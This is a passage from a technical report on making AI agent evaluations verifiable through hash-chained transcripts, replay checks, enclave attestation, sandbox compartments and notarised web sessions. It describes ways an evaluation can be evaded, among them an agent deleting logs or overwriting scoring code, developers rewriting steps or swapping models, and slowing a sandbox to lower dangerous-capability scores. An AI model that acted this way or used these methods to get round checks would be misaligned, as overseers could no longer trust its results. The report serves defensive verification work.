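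The chain contains only the hash of each record, so the developer can reveal a few steps and give just the hashes of the others. The whole evaluation has 8,000 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 256 kilobytes in total.

This protection begins when the developer gives the final value to someone else. Until then, the developer can rewrite step 17 and compute a new, consistent chain in well under a second. Sending each value to an outside party as soon as it exists limits the time for such changes to the duration of one step. A chain that stops at step 30 is also consistent, so the harness needs to add a closing record, as the enclave does. Even a complete, unedited chain shows only what the harness recorded, so another test has to show that the committed model produced the text.

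### Running the model again on the recorded inputs

A replay check uses the recorded web pages instead of the live websites. The checker gives the model the exact text it supposedly received at a given step, such as step 17, and looks at what the model produces. This avoids the main problem with repeating the evaluation, which is that the second run soon visits different pages.

Replaying is also faster than the original run. A model writes one token at a time, but it can read a finished text in parallel and calculate, for every position, which token it would have written next. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a speedup of three to five times, and *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained on many strangers' computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. If the harness only adds to the transcript, one pass over the finished text covers all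 40 steps of a task, and 200 passes cover the evaluation. If the harness shortens old pages, the model's input changes, so the checker needs another pass each time.

An honest replay will still not match perfectly, because the GPU's rounding varies with its workload. In some large models, the other requests on the GPU also affect which parts of the network process a token. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, whom Karvonen and colleagues cite, sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. They got 80 different replies, although the model always took its most likely token. Cai and colleagues compared online services with their own copies of two small models on 100 prompts and never got an exact match. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) found that 4 of 20 repeated runs differed even on a fixed machine.

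One solution is to remove the variation. He and Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU programs that add numbers in the same order however many requests are processed together. With the same type of GPU and the same software, a replay then gives exactly the same tokens, so the checker only has to test whether two texts are equal. *EigenAI* (2026) uses deterministic inference to settle disputes about AI outputs, since a single differing bit would otherwise make an honest operator look dishonest. Exact replay is the best choice for a planned evaluation, because the evaluator can specify the hardware and software in advance, but it doesn't help with a run that has already taken place on an ordinary server.

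For those, the checker has to distinguish differences caused by rounding from those caused by a different model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with fingerprints of the activations. Every 32 tokens, the computer running the model saves the positions and sizes of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Rounding affects large numbers less than small ones, so these should be nearly the same in an honest replay. Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes. At 500 tokens per step, the fingerprints for the model's outputs in the browsing evaluation would take up about 32 megabytes.

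The checker recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size. TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint with more than 38 mismatches, and it also limits the smaller differences between values whose exponents match. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatches, even across different GPUs and software. Using a different model produced at least 125, and adding a short hidden instruction to always praise tacos produced at least 67. In these tests, TOPLOC accepted every honest run and rejected every altered one. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect, and that the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit inference is small.

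A bigger problem for evaluations is that the fingerprints do not show whether the model wrote the text. A developer could have a person write a refusal, run the committed model on it, and save genuine fingerprints.

Karvonen and colleagues close most of this gap with the random seed. In the sampling method they study, the model gives each candidate token *i* a score ℓᵢ, and the software adds a random number *g*ᵢ multiplied by the temperature *T*. It then picks the token with the highest total *z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ. A checker with the same seed gets the same random numbers, and therefore almost always the same token. For each position, the checker computes

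δ = (highest total) − (total of the recorded token).

If the recorded token is also the checker's choice, δ is zero. A rounding difference can reverse the order of two nearly equal candidates, but then δ is tiny. A reply written by a person or another model will often contain tokens with a large δ.

In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With about 300 tokens, the method separated a 4-bit copy from the 16-bit original with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. One step of the browsing agent would provide enough tokens for that. Less drastic changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers accepted runs on several types of GPU as honest, their standard test could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for one model.

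These error rates apply to batches of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues say that a single token usually carries too little information for a reliable decision, which matters when one tool call decides the outcome of a test. Accepting a 2% mismatch rate also allows up to ten tokens to differ in a 500-token reply. In principle, a developer could try many small variations in those tokens and keep the one that steers the agent toward the result they want. Exact replay prevents this because it allows no mismatches.

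### Replaying a secret model

TOPLOC and DiFR require the checker to have the weights. For a secret model, the developer could do the replay in an enclave, but then the reader would have to trust the chip. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses a cryptographic proof instead. The provider commits to the full-precision model in advance, and during the run it commits to the scores used to choose each token. The auditor then selects a reply, and the provider proves how far its scores are from the committed model's. This lets the auditor allow for rounding without seeing the weights.

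Such proofs can be slow. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the provider first fixes its record and then proves only randomly chosen layers of the network, but one inference of Llama-2-70B still took about 13.9 hours. At that rate, 300 steps of the browsing agent, handled one after another, would take nearly six months.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a design that relies on physical separation. This 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is meant for an agreement between rival states, neither of which would trust the other's chips. It separates the recording of evidence from its evaluation:

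1. Simple devices on the network cables copy all traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. They hash it and send only the hashes to the inspecting side. The operator keeps the readable data.
2. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed-off set of computers inside its own facility.
3. These computers check the data against the hashes, reconstruct the requests, and run the model again on separate hardware. Each side uses its own machines, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

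The powerful machine that reruns the model receives the recorded input but not the recorded output, so even if someone has tampered with the machine, it can't copy the expected answer. A small, simple computer that the inspectors trust then compares the new output with the recorded one.

This design suits agent evaluations mainly because the developer does not write the record. The devices capture the model's inputs and outputs before anyone knows which steps the inspectors will choose, so the developer cannot revise the transcript first. The design also needs guards, inspections and sensors against hidden connections, which would be excessive for most company evaluations. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya lists open questions about how much of a data centre's traffic an inspector could reproduce. But an evaluator could adopt the early hashing and the blinded comparison without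 the rest.

According to Cankaya, missing data, or data that don't match their hash, count as a failed inspection. If the hashes match but the replay gives a different output, the cause could be cheating, a false description of the software or a technical fault, and the two sides need a procedure for finding out which.

### How many steps to check

Cankaya's inspectors and the operators of INTELLECT-2 both check random samples. Whether a sample is enough depends on how many steps a cheater has to alter. If *m* of *N* steps are false and the checker examines *n* at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is roughly (1 − *m*/*N*)ⁿ. If 80 of 8,000 steps are false and the checker examines 300, the chance of missing them all is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. If only one step is false, the chance of missing it is 1 − 300/8,000, or about 96%.

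| False steps among 8,000 | Chance that 300 checks miss them all | Checks needed to find at least one with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | Practically zero | About 30 |
| 80 | 5% | About 290 |
| 8 | 74% | About 2,500 |
| 1 | 96% | 7,600 |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting a provider that saves money by regularly using a cheaper model. INTELLECT-2 adds a penalty for failed checks, so even a moderate risk of detection can make cheating unprofitable. Sampling is much less suitable for a safety test in which the agent did one harmful thing and the developer rewrote that step. Readers can ask to see a step they suspect, but they would have no reason to suspect a step that was rewritten successfully.

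The table also depends on each check giving the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues measured their detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, 300 honest steps would produce about three alarms, and 8,000 would produce about 80. The checker would need a stricter threshold, or a second, more exact test for steps that raise an alarm.

With open weights, evaluators have little reason to sample steps, because replaying the whole evaluation costs less than running it did. Sampling makes more sense for cryptographic proofs, since proving 300 steps with Sable would cost about $19, compared with roughly $500 for all 8,000. Even so, many evaluators of an open model would probably pay for the full set. Enclave signatures cover every step, so they don't require sampling.

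### When the model sits behind someone else's server

Many evaluators have neither the weights nor an enclave. They send requests to a provider's endpoint, the web address of a hosted model. They could notarise these exchanges, but the server's certificate identifies only a domain name, so the records would show at most that the company's server sent this reply to a request for model X. The provider could have used a quantised copy, changed models halfway through the 8,000 steps, or sent difficult requests to a stronger model, and every notarised exchange would still be genuine.

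Resellers show that the risk is real. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 187 research papers had used 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. The study tested 24 endpoints from three services by comparing the style of their answers with that of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this test, and another three deviated substantially. On medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. In safety tests, some endpoints produced nearly twice as much harmful content as the official model, while others produced less.

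Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as supporting evidence rather than proof of a model's identity. The strength of this evidence depends on the kind of substitution. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise quantised models from their text, and these did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of many replies worked somewhat better for large models, but when only 20% of the replies came from the quantised copy, it flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens is more sensitive, but requires the original weights and a provider that discloses the probabilities.

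Later audits are better at detecting a switch to a different model. *KBF* (2026) tests which facts a model can recall at the edge of its knowledge. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. However, it also raised an alarm in 61% of cases where the right model used a very different amount of reasoning.

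Two studies from October 2026 address providers that use another model for only some of the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) observes that an honest change of settings shifts all replies a little, whereas partial substitution produces a few that look very unusual for the claimed model. It reports detecting low rates of substitution with few queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of the replies came from another model.

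Auditing a secret model requires a trusted sample of the real model's answers. An auditor checking a reseller can get that sample from the official endpoint, but if the developer under test runs that endpoint, no independent sample exists. The evaluator can still mix fingerprint questions into the 8,000 steps and ask them again months later, which may reveal that the developer now sells a different model from the one it let the evaluator test. This method tests a batch of answers, so it can't show which model wrote a particular reply, such as the one at step 17.

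## How much of the harness and the simulated environment can be attested?

An agent evaluation tests more than the model's weights. Two companies can give the same model different instructions and tools, and the two agents may score very differently. A result therefore has to identify the whole agent, the software that ran the test, and the environment the agent worked in. Unless the agent works on the live web, all of this is ordinary software that an evaluator can hash and run in an enclave. Much of it changes during the test, often because the agent changes it, which makes it harder to attest.

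### What counts as the tested agent

A full description of the browsing agent has six parts:

- the model weights
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every task
- the scaffold, the part of the harness that also ships with the product and that builds the model's input and carries out its tool calls
- the tool list, with the description and code of every tool the model can call
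- the sampling settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of a reply
- the safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests or replies

Leaving out any of these can make a result misleading. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network. According to the report, the tests ran with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. If a safeguard is a filter outside the model, the weight hash is the same whether the filter is on or off.

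The developer can hash each part separately and then hash the six results together. This gives one short value for the whole agent and still lets the developer publish some parts while keeping others, such as the system prompt, secret.

The tool list is the part most likely to change unnoticed, because many agents can pick up new tools while running. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to write and test code and then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials remain valid, so they don't reveal the change. An enclave attestation doesn't reveal it either, because the agent's program is the same and the new tool arrived after launch.

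Zhou's remedy is a "skills manifest", a list of each tool's identifier, version, code hash and permissions. The agent's certificate contains a hash of this list. Whenever the agent requests access, the checking software hashes the current list and refuses if the result differs from the hash in the certificate. Messages and memories don't affect the hash, so ordinary conversation doesn't cause a refusal. In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents, Zhou's full system, which also checks the model and keeps a tamper-evident log, detected all seven attack scenarios without a false alarm. The system added less than 0.02% overhead.

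In the browsing evaluation, this would expose a developer who gave the agent direct access to a ticket database halfway through the 200 tasks. It would miss some changes to existing closed-source tools, because the manifest contains only a hash of each tool's public description. A search company could replace its whole ranking system and the hash would stay the same. The check also has to run on software that the developer can't alter, so the manifest works best together with the enclave. Otherwise the developer could make the harness hash the old list while giving the model the new one.

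### A measurement describes the state at launch

Suppose the evaluator replaces the live websites with a simulated web shop. The shop can come as a container image, which packages a program with its libraries and starting data. Anyone with the image can compute its hash, and an enclave can run the image.

The measurement may not cover the whole simulated environment. *Arca* (2026) describes how an AMD processor hashes the memory that a virtual machine starts with, including the operating system's kernel and its configuration. The shop's database is on a disk that the machine reads later, so the attestation covers the database only if the measured start-up code checks the disk's hash before using the disk.

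Even for the software it covers, the measurement describes only the state at launch. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, explains that a valid attestation doesn't rule out a later compromise of the software.

In an agent evaluation, the agent is supposed to change the environment by putting a ticket in the basket, editing files and perhaps installing a program, whereas in most enclave applications a change to the software after launch would be a sign of an attack. After 40 steps, the simulated shop's memory and disk no longer match any published hash. The launch measurement is taken before the agent acts, so it is the same whether the agent bought a ticket or rewrote the whole price list.

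An evaluator can collect evidence about later states in several ways. One uses registers, available in some enclaves, that software can add to but not reset. To record an event *x*, such as loading a new task, the chip replaces the register's value *R* with *H*(*R*, *H*(*x*)). The hash chain for transcripts works the same way, except that here the chip holds the current value, so the machine's operator can't secretly start a new chain.

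The harness can also hash the disk at the end of a task, which ties the score to the exact state the grader examined. If the simulation is deterministic, with a simulated clock and a fixed random seed, a checker can start from the published image, repeat the recorded actions and see whether the final hash matches. A small web shop could be built this way, but a complete operating system rarely behaves exactly the same from one run to the next.

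Another approach is to attest the agent's actions rather than the machine's state. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for agents on supercomputers, AEGIS, which attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from the job it was authorised to do. An evaluator could similarly use measured software to check that the browsing agent never opened a page outside the simulation.

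If the evaluator runs all 200 tasks in the same virtual machine, the launch measurement covers only the first task's starting state. The second task may begin with a ticket already in the basket. To attest every starting state, the evaluator needs either a new machine for each task or measured software that restores a hashed copy of the disk before each one.

### Keeping the agent away from the record

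An agent that can change its environment may also be able to change the evidence. With a command line on the machine that holds the transcript and the grader, it could delete log entries or overwrite the scoring script, on purpose or by accident. An enclave around the whole machine would not prevent this, because it protects the programs inside from outsiders but not from each other. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines an AI sandbox as an environment that is both bounded and instrumented, meaning that it confines the agent and measures it. For attested results, it is safer to put the measuring instruments on separate machines from the agent.

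The browsing evaluation could use four compartments, each a virtual machine with its own attestation:

| Compartment | Contents | Supplied by | What changes during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sandbox | Browser, files, simulated web shop | Evaluator | Anything the agent can reach |
| Model server | Weights and inference software | Developer | Only the text in progress |
| Gateway and recorder | Task list, tool routing, transcript | Evaluator | The transcript grows |
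| Grader | Scoring code and correct answers | Evaluator | Nothing until the task ends |

All traffic passes through the gateway, which runs the agent loop and records every message. When the task ends, the gateway stops the sandbox, hashes the disk and gives the grader a read-only copy. The agent never has a connection to the grader, so it can't look up the answers or edit the scoring code, although a badly written grader will still give wrong scores. The gateway also records responses from outside services but can't verify on its own that they are genuine.

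The arrangement fails if the sandbox has another way out. *Airlock* (2026), a system for confining rogue agents, closes such routes on Arm processors. The agent's virtual machine and the gateway each have a policy that names the other by its launch measurement, and the agent's policy permits no other partner. Trusted firmware checks that the two policies agree, then gives the two machines a region of shared memory that nothing else can access and removes any memory the agent's machine shares with the host computer. The firmware also adds the accepted policy to one of the gateway's registers, so the gateway's attestation shows which sandbox the gateway was connected to and that the sandbox could share memory with nothing else. Airlock binds its log to the same attestation.

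Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of separate compartments in *AgenTEE*, a system for phones and similar devices, where the companies that supply the model, the agent software and the apps may not trust one another. Each component runs in its own virtual machine, and the component's owner loads the secret part only after checking the attestation, as in *Attestable Audits*.

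Compared with ordinary programs on the same device, the compartments added between 4.1% and 5.1% to the time for a query. About half or more of this came from using virtual machines, not from the enclave protection. Processors with this Arm technology were not yet on sale, so the team used a prototype on a cheap development board, where a single query took between a minute and a half and eight minutes. The models had at most about a billion weights, and each figure is the median of nine queries. The team timed only the traffic between agent and model, not the traffic with tools, so the delay from sending thousands of web pages through a gateway is still unknown, although it is unlikely to matter much next to the time a large model needs to read them.

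*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which are already in data centres. The processor and GPU enclaves attest to each other, and the system keeps a tamper-evident log of the agents' actions. Agents performed as well on Omega as they did without enclaves.

Omega puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine because a host can run only about 500 such machines. The browsing evaluation could exceed that limit, since running all 200 tasks at once with a separate sandbox, recorder and grader for each would take 600 machines. If the tasks shared one recorder and one grader, 202 would be enough, besides the model server. Putting several agents in one machine reduces the number further, but the reader then has to trust Omega's own software to keep the agents apart.

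None of these systems was built for evaluations, and the work of combining them is unfinished. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) surveyed enclave protection for agents and found no widely established framework that covers an agent end to end. They stress that protecting one component does not automatically protect the others. In their single-agent model, storage, search systems and outside tools remain wholly or partly outside the protected area even when the AI model and its local memory are inside.

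### A public wrapper around a private agent

If the scaffold is public, it can run in the gateway. A developer may prefer to keep it secret, since a good scaffold is a commercial advantage. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, solve a closely related problem. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies and blocks those that break a rule. A developer may claim to use a well-known guardrail but skip it to save time, and users of an online agent have no way to tell. Their system proves that the guardrail ran without exposing the agent:

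1. An enclave loads a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail, and the hardware measures it.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the enclave. The only language model available to the agent is a proxy inside the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to every input, tool call and output.
3. For a user's message *x* and the agent's reply *r*, the wrapper obtains an attestation that contains *H*(*x*, *r*).
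4. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, compares it with the attested one, and checks the hash of the message and reply.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To simulate tampering, they changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the reply 100 times. The check failed every time, as it should. This confirms that the implementation works, but they did not try to fool the guardrail or break the enclave.

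The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Operation | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a reply, safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing a reply, factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

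The extra time comes from encryption and from passing network traffic through proxies. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds, which would add 13 minutes over 8,000 sequential steps.

The enclave's machine cost $0.192 an hour, which is only about $4.60 a day but 18.5 times the $0.0104 an hour for the machine it replaced. That cheaper machine is very small and sufficient for OpenClaw alone. The enclave needs a larger one because it has to keep an entire operating system and all the supporting software in memory. The increase would be much smaller for an evaluator who runs a browser and a simulated shop, since that requires a large machine anyway.

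An evaluator could put a recorder where Jin and colleagues put the guardrail, and let the developer load a private agent scaffold into the wrapper. In their system, the hardware does not measure the private agent, so a developer could load a different one for the difficult tasks. To reveal a swap, the wrapper should hash the agent as it loads and include that hash in every attestation. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, also ran on a server outside the enclave. The public code shows which service the wrapper called, but confirming which weights that service ran would require separate evidence.

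The attestation must also include the user's message. In the version that Jin and colleagues demonstrated on Telegram, the attested data contain the reply but not the question. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent's reply begins with "No". Someone could present a short reply like this with a different question, and it would still pass the check.

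Jin and colleagues warn that the unmeasured agent is also a security risk. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, the agent can bypass the guardrail while the measurement remains correct. They suggest allowing developers to load only prompts and other non-executable text. That would exclude most secret scaffolds, which are largely code, so an evaluator would have to run them in a separate compartment.

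They also warn against treating a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, so many harmful exchanges would come with a valid proof. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also practise against it in private until something gets through. The same caution applies to a tested agent's safeguards, since an attestation can show that a filter was running but not how much it blocked.

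### Resource limits belong in the measured configuration

Two evaluators can use the same agent, tasks and container image and still run different tests. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reported that hardware settings alone changed the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 6 percentage points (*p* < 0.01). That gap is larger than the difference between the top models on many leaderboards.

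ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource allowances. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented spurious failures, such as when the system stops a program that briefly needs too much memory. Above that level, extra resources helped agents solve tasks they could not otherwise solve. For instance, an agent with plenty of memory can install a large software library that would crash a smaller machine.

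A 6-point spread is as large as the widest range that Bjarnason and colleagues found between single runs with unchanged settings. Averaging over more runs reduces random variation but not the effect of the hardware. On the browsing agent's 200 tasks, 6 points would be 12 tasks.

Processor, memory and time limits therefore belong in the configuration that the enclave measures. But Anthropic's study points out that specifying resources doesn't ensure that they are enforced consistently. Enclaves don't solve this problem, because the host computer usually still controls how much processor time and memory each virtual machine gets. On Arm, Abdollahi and colleagues describe how the untrusted host software keeps control of scheduling. A developer who wanted a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could slow the sandbox until the agent ran out of time, without changing the measured software.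 The recorder should log every time-out, memory failure and elapsed time, using a clock that the host can't set.

The benchmark's maintainers have since adopted Anthropic's method. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, they ran the tasks with generous resources and then chose limits that did not affect the score. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached its output length limit, and the maintainers note that they had not enabled a setting that allows longer outputs. The model's score partly reflects that choice, so the sampling settings count as part of the tested agent.

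The hashes could also be organised to match the new version numbers. A change in the first number means that the tasks, tools or resources have changed, so evaluators must run the agents again. A change in the second means that they can keep the old transcripts and only grade them again, and a change in the third leaves the results valid. A single hash of the entire benchmark would change in all three cases, even for a corrected typo in the documentation. With separate hashes for the environment, the grader and the documentation, a reader can see whether an old result is still valid.

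### Simulations with many machines

Some evaluations simulate a whole network of computers, so the attestation must cover the connections between machines as well as each machine's disk. Firewall rules and the agent's starting point determine which machines the agent can reach, but these settings are often part of the host's virtual network, outside all the machines. To attest them, an evaluator could route every connection through a measured gateway and publish the network rules together with the machines' measurements.

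The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, which simulates the computers of a fictional company that does sensitive research, shows how such a test can go wrong. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's news article about the results, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

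Despite this preparation, a configuration error initially gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they were effectively like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The results are therefore strong evidence about what the models can do from inside, but weaker evidence about whether they could break in from the internet. The institute disclosed the error and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

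Suppose the institute had run Zero Energy in enclaves and the error was in the configuration files it had approved. The published hash would have covered the faulty files, every run would have matched it, and every signature would have been valid. An attestation lets a reader check the launched configuration against the approved one, so it would have exposed a run that departed from the approved files, such as one with outdated firewall rules, but not an error in the files themselves.

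Once someone noticed the problem, the hashes would still have shown which runs used the faulty configuration, and nobody could have claimed later that a particular run used a corrected one.

To catch such errors earlier, an evaluator can attest properties of the environment as well as its hash, an idea that *Attestation is All You Need* traces to older attestation research. Before each run, measured software could try to connect from the agent's starting machine to every other machine, and stop the run if the results differ from a list of intended connections. This would probably have caught the extra access in Zero Energy. But this approach works only for properties that the evaluator thought to specify, and in a network with no planted route, the evaluator doesn't know in advance which weaknesses the agent will find.

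## How can responses from live websites and outside tools be authenticated?

During a browsing task, the agent opens a railway company's website, and the harness records a page that offers a ticket for €45. A reader of the transcript may want to know whether the company's server sent that page. The browser used an encrypted connection and checked the server's certificate, but neither is evidence for anyone outside the connection. Anyone who wants such evidence has to arrange for it before the agent opens the page.

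### Why an encrypted connection convinces only the client

Websites encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. A session begins with a handshake, in which the server signs part of the exchange with a private key. A certificate links this key to the website's domain name, so the client can check that it has reached the right server. The handshake also gives both sides the same secret session keys, and they use only these keys for the rest of the session. The sender encrypts each message and adds an authentication code, a checksum that nobody can compute without the shared keys.

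The client can trust the code because only the server could have sent it, but a third party can't, because the client has the key too. After the session, the harness could write a page with a fare of €45, compute a valid code for it and say that the railway company sent it. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* compares such a transcript to a screenshot, which anyone can edit.

A zero-knowledge proof made after the session can't establish that a page is genuine. It could show that the authentication codes match the page, but a forged page would have matching codes too. The evidence has to come from another party that takes part during the session, from secure hardware, or from the server.

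### Notarised web sessions

TLSNotary is an open-source protocol developed by a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation. In its main mode, the client shares control of the session keys with a notary. They use multi-party computation, a technique that lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their secret inputs. For the browsing agent, a session would go as follows:

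1. The harness connects to the railway company's server. During the handshake, the harness and the notary compute the session keys jointly, and each ends up with only a share of them.
2. They encrypt the request together, and the harness sends it. The harness can't forge a response at this point, because a valid authentication code requires both shares.
3. The harness commits to the request and response. Only the harness learns the readable text.
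4. The notary signs the commitments to the data and to the server's identity.
5. The harness later reveals the page, or parts of it. A reader checks that the revealed text matches the commitments, that the notary's signature is valid, and that the certificate belongs to the railway company.

The design goes back to *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a three-party handshake for modern versions of TLS that needs neither secure hardware nor changes to the website. A notarised session looks like any other to the server, although statistical analysis of the timing might reveal it, according to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

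The reader has to trust that the notary did not collude with the harness, because together they hold the complete keys and could invent the whole session. Anyone who can be online during the run can avoid this by acting as the notary. If a developer runs the browsing agent, for example, the evaluator could notarise its sessions and would not have to trust anyone else about where the pages came from. People who read the score later would still have to trust the evaluator. Readers can also demand signatures from several independent notaries, but each notary needs its own session, and a ticket site may give a different price each time.

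Revealing only part of a page creates another risk, which the DECO paper calls a context-integrity attack. For example, the harness could reveal "€45" from an authentic page and present it as the ticket price when it was the price of a seat reservation. DECO prevents this by also proving where the text appears in the page's structure. For public web pages, revealing the whole page is simpler.

### A cheaper mode in which the notary relays the traffic

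Because joint computation is slow, TLSNotary added a second mode, described in *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026). In this mode, the harness has the complete keys, but its traffic passes through the notary, which keeps a copy of the encrypted messages. The harness then proves in zero knowledge that its keys belong to the handshake the notary relayed. It can't change the page afterwards because the notary already has the encrypted version.

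This also requires trusting the network between the notary and the website. An attacker who diverts that connection can send the notary traffic from a fake server. A dishonest developer would be well placed to do this because its harness holds the keys needed to make a fake response look valid.

The relay can also change the test. The website receives requests from the notary's address instead of the harness's, and many sites block data-centre addresses to keep out bots. An agent that gets an error page instead of the shop will fail for a reason unrelated to its ability. A harness that already runs in a data centre has the same problem without a notary.

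TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compare the two modes for a request of 1 KB and a response of 2 KB:

| Connection | Shared keys | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

With shared keys, uploading about 30 MB of cryptographic material before the handshake takes most of the total time on slow connections. An evaluator with a data-centre connection should get times near or below those for fibre.

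A larger response takes longer to authenticate only if the harness hides part of it. To reveal the whole response, the harness can give the notary the key for server-to-client traffic, along with a proof that the key came from the recorded handshake. The notary then decrypts the page itself. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) found that the total time with this method stayed almost the same for responses from 1 KB to 51 KB, while hiding a single byte of a 51 KB response added about three seconds. The harness can still hide part of the request, so the agent's login cookies need not become public.

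### Enclave proxies

An enclave can also do the notary's job, a design that Grigor and colleagues trace to an earlier system called Town Crier. The harness sends its request to a program in the enclave, which opens its own TLS connection to the website, checks the certificate, reads the response and signs it. The attestation shows which program did this. The machine's operator can block or delay a response but can't alter it, because the session keys never leave the enclave.

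The gateway from the simulated web shop could do the same job for live websites. The browser normally encrypts its traffic all the way to the website, so a gateway in between can't read it, but the evaluator can set up the browser to accept a certificate from the gateway. The gateway then decrypts each request, forwards it over a new connection and signs the response. Many companies inspect their employees' web traffic this way.

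The reader now has to trust the chip maker and the proxy's code. The enclave can also read all the data, including passwords, whereas a notary in the shared-key mode can read none of it. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) discusses this trade-off for Peer, which converts ordinary money into cryptocurrency and must confirm users' bank payments. Peer cut the time for these checks from about 30 seconds to under one second by moving them from a relay to an Amazon Nitro enclave.

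TLSNotary, which acknowledges that it is not neutral, agrees that Peer's move to Amazon's enclave system makes payment confirmations harder to forge. Peer alone used to hold the signing key, but a forger would now have to subvert Amazon's system. However, users' login details now leave their devices, and their secrecy depends on Amazon's hardware and keys. As of June 2026, Peer had not published the enclave's source code, so users could check that the expected program was running but not what it did with their data. The 30-second figure also came from an older relay, and TLSNotary's current one takes less than two seconds.

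For most of the browsing evaluation, the loss of secrecy hardly matters because the pages are public and the agent can use test accounts that hold no real money. If an evaluator does need secrecy, the notary's software can run inside an enclave, which combines the two designs. The operator then can't easily sign a session that never happened, and the notary still can't read the traffic. When Grigor and colleagues tried this, a series of 32 messages took 152 seconds instead of 136.

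### What VET measured

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five commercial language models through enclave proxies and notarised sessions for VET, their framework for checking agents. Each call had a 500-byte request and a 1 KB response, and the multiples in the table compare each time with that of a direct call.

| Model | Direct | Enclave proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
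|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s (1.05×) | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s (1.09×) | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s (1.02×) | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s (1.00×) | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
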